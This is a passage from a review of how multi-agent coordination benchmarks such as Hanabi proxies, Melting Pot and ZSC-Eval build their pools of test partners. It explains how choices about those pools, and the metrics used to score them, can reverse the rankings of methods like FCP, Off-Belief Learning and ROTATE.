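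Researchers who want to test an agent must register the experiment in advance. They then receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games with the proxies, which stay on the organisers' server. They can train on 3,079 of the human games, about 2% of the total. The table shows average scores out of 25.

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to an imitation of the public games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
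| FCP | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| The proxies' training method, public games only | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the players' conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation of the public games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *Best response to an imitation of all the games* | *22.59* | *18.80* |
| *The proxies themselves* | *22.76* | *20.86* |

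Off-Belief Learning, a method that avoids relying on arbitrary conventions, did best in two-player games without using any human data, but Dizdarević and colleagues had no three-player version to test. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had the highest three-player score among the methods that followed the data limit. It played only 100 games, so its small lead over the next method means little.

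Comparing the two best-response agents roughly shows how much the private data helps. Using all the human games instead of only the public ones raised the score by about 3 points with two players and 7 with three. In the two-player game, this put the agent ahead of Off-Belief Learning. Part of the gain may come from learning more about how people play. But the proxies learned from the same games, so the agent may also have learned habits specific to these proxies. Testing both agents with people, or with proxies trained on other people's games, could show how much of the gain comes from each.

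The proxies' general style isn't secret. All the games used the H-group conventions, a collection of strategies popular on the website. Describing these conventions to DeepSeek-R1 raised its two-player score from 5.43 to 9.91. The server keeps the exact policies secret, but designers can still prepare agents for the conventions, much as they can prepare for Melting Pot's bots by reading about them.

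### The cost to reproducibility

Dizdarević and colleagues criticise earlier work for using private data and private test partners, because this makes results hard to reproduce. But they keep 98% of their own data and all of their proxies private. Their system is still an improvement, since any registered researcher can get a score with the same partners. However, outsiders can't retrain the proxies, examine them to find out why an agent failed, or check the claim that they play like people. If the server shuts down, outsiders will also be unable to add new methods to the comparison.

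The limit of one run per key also means that researchers can test only one trained agent, and another training run of the same method might produce a much better or worse one, as happened with HSP in Overcooked. Playing a thousand games averages out the luck of the cards, but not this variation between training runs. Based on the proxies' own results, the standard error for a strong pair would be only about 0.07 points. Allowing one run for each of several agents, all registered in advance, would measure the variation between training runs and still prevent researchers from adjusting their agents between tests.

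Releasing the partners after a contest makes the results easier to check. Smith and colleagues have released Concordia's scenarios and the submitted agents, so other researchers can rerun the contest with the same version of the software and the same language model. But the hidden scenarios can no longer serve as a secret test, so the next contest needs new ones.

Secret tests also require the organisers to do all the computing. If all 23 finalists in the Melting Pot contest had chosen three submissions, the final would have required about 280,000 episodes. Participants can't easily reproduce the official test to find out what went wrong. In the Concordia contest, some struggled to replicate the online evaluation on their own computers, and the organisers changed the evaluation model partway through, so earlier scores were a poor guide to later ones.

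Organisers could reduce these drawbacks by replacing the secret partners on a fixed schedule and releasing the old ones each time. If they published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the partner files at the start, anyone could later confirm that the released partners were the ones registered for the test. Researchers would still have to wait to examine the partners, but they could eventually check the scores.

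## Which choices in building the pool change the verdict?

Suppose agent X scores 0.9 with one type of partner and 0.3 with another, while agent Y scores 0.6 with both. If a share p of the pool belongs to the first type, X's average is

$$0.9p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.6p$$

and Y's is always 0.6. X comes out ahead if more than half of the partners are of the first type, and behind if fewer than half are. The table shows three pools of 20 partners.

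| Partners of the first and second type | X, mean | X, interquartile mean | X, worst partner | Y, by any measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 4 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 4 and 16 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The agents are the same in every row. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters, gives the larger group too much weight, and a ranking by worst partner always favours Y. Melting Pot and ZSC-Eval rarely set such proportions directly, so the proportions usually result from several other choices about the partners.

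### Who decides which behaviours count

Both suites train partners by rewarding events, so a partner can learn to seek or avoid only the events a designer has listed. DeepMind could train an altruist for Clean Up because the game records cleaning. For football, ZSC-Eval lists passes, catches, shots, assists, possession and goals, but Wang and colleagues gave assists and possession a weight of zero, so only the other four affect a partner's preferences.

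The lists omit some habits that strongly affect a teammate. In Blocked Corridor, one cook might always back out of the narrow passage to let the other through, while another might never give way, but ZSC-Eval's Overcooked list has no event for this. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* uses a suitable measure, the number of blocked moves per delivery. ZSC-Eval's designers could add it if they noticed that it was missing.

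A partner could also pick up an unlisted habit by chance. ZSC-Eval's selection would not account for it, because BR-Div, which measures how varied the best responses are, counts the same listed events.

Wang and colleagues base their approach on the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal amounts to maximising a total of rewards. Even if that is true, a weighted sum of a few kitchen events may not express every goal. They acknowledge this limit, and add that designers must understand the game thoroughly to write the list of events and can hardly cover every situation.

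As a remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest automating reward design, for example with language models. A language model might well propose giving way in a corridor, but somebody would still have to make the game detect it and check that the resulting partner behaves as intended. Melting Pot's puppets allow more complicated habits because their scripts can include conditions, but a designer has to think of those habits too.

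Researchers can at least compare partners without a list of events. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use cross-play returns to group their training partners. Each partner comes from a pair of agents that trained together. If J(A, B) is the return when the first player of pair A joins the second player of pair B, the similarity of the pairs is

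$$s(A,B)=\frac{J(A,B)+J(B,A)}{J(A,A)+J(B,B)}$$

Suppose two pairs each earn 200 points on their own. If they earn 180 after swapping players, their similarity is 0.9. If they earn only 80 because one pair walks clockwise and the other anticlockwise, their similarity is 0.4. Event counts wouldn't show this difference. The method can help researchers choose among existing partners, but it can't create a partner with a habit that no reward or training run produced.

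### Chosen situations and sampled preferences

Melting Pot starts from a social situation, such as a group with free riders, and makes bots to fit it. This makes a failure fairly easy to interpret. If the focal agents do well with altruists and badly with free riders, a researcher can start by examining how they respond to free riding.

Missing situations are much harder to identify. Agapiou and colleagues drew on economics, evolutionary biology, game theory and artificial life, aiming for a "maximally diverse set of interdependencies and incentives". They also chart the concepts each game involves, but describe the chart as only a rough guide. Neither the chart nor the number of scenarios measures coverage. Version 2.0 has about five scenarios per game, but all five could require much the same response.

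To measure coverage, researchers need to know the full set of possibilities. Ni and colleagues use a game small enough for them to work out that set. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob tries to guess the number. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 codes that give each number its own signal, so a pool whose Alices use six of them covers a quarter. Nobody has a similar list of all the ways to behave in Clean Up.

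ZSC-Eval samples combinations of preferences, which can produce partners nobody would have thought to script, such as a cook that is rewarded for taking dishes but not for serving soup. BR-Div can compare how varied two partner sets of the same size are, but it doesn't measure what share of all useful responses either set covers.

Choosing a varied set also changes how common each type of partner is. Suppose nine in ten candidates are of the type that suits agent X, but the selected set has equal numbers of both types. X's average drops from 0.84 to 0.60, and its lead over Y disappears. Wang and colleagues want this kind of balance because the proportions among the candidates partly reflect how the researchers chose the rewards. But they also present the pool as an approximation of the partners an agent will meet in use. If most of those partners were of the type that suits X, X would be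 the better choice, but the balanced pool would not show its advantage.

### Partners that react

In Clean Up, reciprocators stop cleaning if too few others clean. Testing with them therefore exposes an agent that relies on its partners to keep cleaning whatever the agent does, a fault that testing with unconditional altruists can't reveal.

ZSC-Eval's partners also respond to what is happening in the kitchen. A cook may add an onion to a pot that has room and do something else if the pot is full. But in Wang and colleagues' formal description, a partner chooses its action from the current state alone. If another cook covered a counter in onions and the onions were later cleared, the partner couldn't take that earlier behavior into account.

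A partner whose network has memory could in principle learn to work out what kind of teammate it has, but ZSC-Eval's training does little to reward this, because each partner trains with a single teammate that is learning to suit it. The pool is therefore a poor test of whether an agent can earn a partner's trust or win it back.

Training with only one teammate can also make a partner brittle. Wang, Nativi and colleagues describe a robot chef in a corridor kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. The robot's best response keeps away from it, so the robot never stops. Any other teammate may come too close early on, leaving the stopped robot blocking the kitchen.

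ZSC-Eval checks only that a partner can complete a delivery with its best response, so it could accept a partner that makes an early mistake impossible to repair. An agent's low score with that partner might reflect a single such mistake. Melting Pot reduces this risk by training bots with several kinds of player, though a bot may still behave oddly with a kind that was absent from its training.

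### Skill and hostility

Both suites include some partners saved before they finished training. Pairing agents with these less skilled partners shows which agents can do only half the job. In Melting Pot's cooking game, when each was paired with a skilled cook, Cross and colleagues' language-model agent earned about 2.6 times as much as the self-play agent. With a less skilled cook, it earned about 5.8 times as much. A pool made up only of experts would have made the self-play agent look much better.

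Skilled partners expose a different fault in agents, that they get in the way, as the trained agents did among Melting Pot's competent chefs. Partners saved during training may still be poor models of unskilled people, because a half-trained cook may never have learned to serve soup, whereas a distracted person knows how but forgets the pot.

Hostile partners matter most in games where one player can gain by harming another. In Overcooked, the cooks share the game's reward, and ZSC-Eval includes that reward when training every partner. A partner may still harm its teammate as a side effect of pursuing its own preferences, but it gains nothing from the harm.

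This makes ZSC-Eval's pool unsuitable for testing whether others can exploit an agent. An agent that always does whatever work its partner leaves undone could score very well in ZSC-Eval, since both cooks get the points. Among Clean Up's free riders, the same habit would keep it at the river while the others ate the apples. A better test needs a game with separate rewards and partners that gain by taking advantage of the agent. Adding saboteurs to Overcooked wouldn't be enough, because a saboteur gains nothing in the game by lowering the shared score.

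Melting Pot includes bots that defect, overharvest or attack. They expose agents that can't protect themselves, as long as a good response exists and agents can learn it. If the bots are so strong that every agent loses badly, as most did in King of the Hill, it is hard to tell from the scores which agent is better.

Researchers can also exclude hostile partners by setting a minimum level of competence. Wang, Nativi and colleagues require each test partner to earn at least K points on average with its best response:

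$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi,BR(\pi))\big]\ge K$$

Here V is the return that partner π and its best response earn together. ZSC-Eval requires at least one delivery, which roughly corresponds to K = 20 in the standard kitchens. Raising K to 100 would remove more saboteurs, but also cooperative partners with little skill and partners with awkward preferences. An agent that works unusually well with such partners would then lose its advantage.

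### How many strangers

The number of unfamiliar partners in each game can reverse a ranking even when the pool stays the same. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends Overcooked to up to five cooks. Its method, N-XPlay, trains an agent with copies of itself and with partners from a varied population. The test partners are four self-play agents, each saved at three levels of skill.

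| Cooks in the kitchen | Unfamiliar cooks | Higher average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | N-XPlay |
| 5 | 1 | Self-play |
| 5 | 3 | N-XPlay |

Four copies of a self-play agent can do most of the work among themselves, so one unfamiliar partner has little effect on how well they do. They do worse as unfamiliar partners make up more of the team. In a kitchen layout where cooks could work independently, self-play did well regardless of how many partners were unfamiliar.

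The best training mix also depended on the test. In three-cook kitchens, agents trained with one outside partner did best with one stranger, and agents trained with two did best with two. Testing only one mix therefore tends to favour methods that trained with that mix. These averages give N-XPlay some advantage, because Abderezaei and colleagues used its best-performing version, whereas self-play had only one version.

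Melting Pot's resident and visitor modes expose agents that do well only as a majority or only as a minority. ZSC-Eval's Overcooked games can't expose such agents because they always have one ego agent and one partner. Its football drill can include one or two held-out partners, but the average weights the two cases unequally. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, six partners make 6 line-ups with one held-out partner and 36 with two. If the drill's 168 combinations keep those proportions, six in seven have more held-out partners than ego agents.

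### Averages and worst partners

An agent can fail completely with a rare type of partner and still get a good main score in either suite. A worst-partner score shows that failure, but it doesn't measure how the agent does with its other partners.

The worst-partner score also depends on the size of the pool. If every other score stays the same, adding a partner can lower the minimum but never raise it. A single brittle partner, such as the robot chef, can determine the result. Wang, Nativi and colleagues use between 9 and 13 test partners depending on the game, so an agent's worst scores in games with different numbers of partners aren't directly comparable.

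The table compares the two suites' choices and the failures that each is likely to miss.

| Choice | Melting Pot | ZSC-Eval | Melting Pot can miss | ZSC-Eval can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours that count | Designers pick each bot's habit and the events that teach it | Designers write a list of events and weights | Habits nobody thought of | Habits that no listed event captures |
| Source of variety | Chosen social situations | Sampled preferences, then a varied subset | Gaps between the situations | Failures with partners that are common in use but rare in the pool |
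| Reactions to others | Some bots reciprocate or retaliate | Partners respond to the current state | Reactions more subtle than the scripts | Inability to earn or rebuild trust |
| Skill | Chosen for each scenario, with weaker cooks in some kitchens | Finished partners and versions about half as good | Trouble with skill levels outside the chosen bots | Trouble with people whose mistakes differ from a half-trained agent's |
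| Hostile partners | Included in many games | Discouraged by the shared reward, and dropped if no delivery is possible | Differences between agents when the bots beat them all | Exploitability |
| Strangers per game | Majorities and minorities | One in Overcooked, one or two in football | Mixes outside the chosen scenarios | Dependence on a majority of familiar cooks in Overcooked |
| Main score | Mean focal return | Interquartile mean of BR-Prox ratios | A failure in one scenario, after averaging over many | A failure with fewer than a quarter of the partners |

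### Rankings with different pools

Researchers can test the same agents in several ways to see how much these choices matter. Wang, Nativi and colleagues did this for ROTATE, their method of repeatedly training new partners that expose the agent's weaknesses. Their main pool combines self-play agents, hand-written cooks and partners trained with BRDiv, Rahman and colleagues' method for producing partners that need different responses. They removed candidates that added no variety in cross-play.

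The agents also played with an imitation of human players. The table shows the results for Cramped Room, a small kitchen where cooks easily bump into each other. The middle column divides the return with each agent's worst partner by an estimate of the best possible return with that partner. The last column divides by what two copies of the human imitation earn together.

| Method | Mean return, main pool | Worst partner, main pool | Human imitation |
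|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 175.1 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| CoMeDi | 145.2 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| FCP | 129.0 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| COLE | 127.1 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Minimax Return | 107.9 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| BRDiv | 100.3 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| PAIRED | 85.8 | 0.27 | 0.49 |

FCP came third with the main pool, about level with COLE, but last by a wide margin with the human imitation. Wang, Nativi and colleagues found that FCP did best with the pool's self-play agents, which resemble its training partners, and worse with the hand-written and BRDiv partners. Its average therefore depended partly on how many self-play agents the pool contained.

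Minimax Return, which trains with partners that try to lower the agent's score, ranks fifth by mean return and second by return with the worst partner. This difference in rank means little, because four methods scored 0.27 or 0.28 with their worst partners. FCP's drop is much larger than the uncertainty in the scores, but one type of human imitation may not represent people well.

Cramped Room also seems much easier with some partners than with others. Gessler and colleagues found that self-play agents do almost as well there with partners from separate training runs as with partners from their own. A researcher using that pool could conclude that the layout tests hardly any coordination, but methods differed greatly there when paired with Wang, Nativi and colleagues' partners.

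Changing how test partners are rewarded can matter as much as changing their training method. Wang, Nativi and colleagues used the same learning algorithm to train two types of self-play partner for Counter Circuit. One type learned to carry onions around the counter, while the other got extra reward for passing them across. FCP did well with the carriers but not especially well with the passers. "Self-play agents" is therefore too vague a description of a test pool unless the researchers explain how they rewarded the agents.

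The choice of pool changed the order of ROTATE's rivals more than it changed ROTATE's own position. ROTATE came first in five of the six games by mean, median, interquartile mean and score with the worst partner. When paired with the human imitation, it had the highest average in two of five kitchens, and no other method clearly beat it in the other three. However, ROTATE's designers also assembled the test pool, and they assumed that test partners act in good faith and choose actions based only on the current state.

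The partners in Ni and colleagues' pool come from less varied sources. For each Overcooked layout, they trained ten held-out partners, each with a randomly altered reward, and made the training partners the same way. Their agent guesses which group a partner belongs to and switches to a policy trained for that group. In six of seven layouts, with the whole kitchen visible, it matched or beat a single policy trained with all the training partners.

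This is good evidence that the agent can recognise new partners from a familiar source, but weaker evidence about partners that react to the agent or come from another source. The averages might also not show which partners benefited. In the Large Room layout, Ni and colleagues' method sorted the ten training partners into three groups. They could sort the test partners too and report a score for each group, so that a large group doesn't dominate the result.

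*PopGen* (2026), a study of another method for generating varied partners, reports both averages and scores with individual held-out partners. In the game Point-Mass Rendezvous, FCP averaged 1.68 with its own training partners and MEP 1.32 with its own. With the held-out partners, MEP led by 1.45 to 0.93. Each gap is about twice its standard error over five training runs, so the reversal is probably real. But the two methods had different training partners, and FCP's may have been easier to work with.

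The largest contrast comes from two studies of the card game Hanabi. Off-Belief Learning averaged 21.04 out of 25 with Dizdarević and colleagues' human-like partners. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025), it did well with agents trained by the same algorithm but averaged only 3.8 with 40 other unseen partners. The studies may have used different versions of the method, which could explain part of the gap, but the partners probably explain much of the rest. Off-Belief Learning avoids arbitrary conventions, so it may work with human-like hints that reveal useful information about the cards, but not with a private code that two agents developed in self-play.
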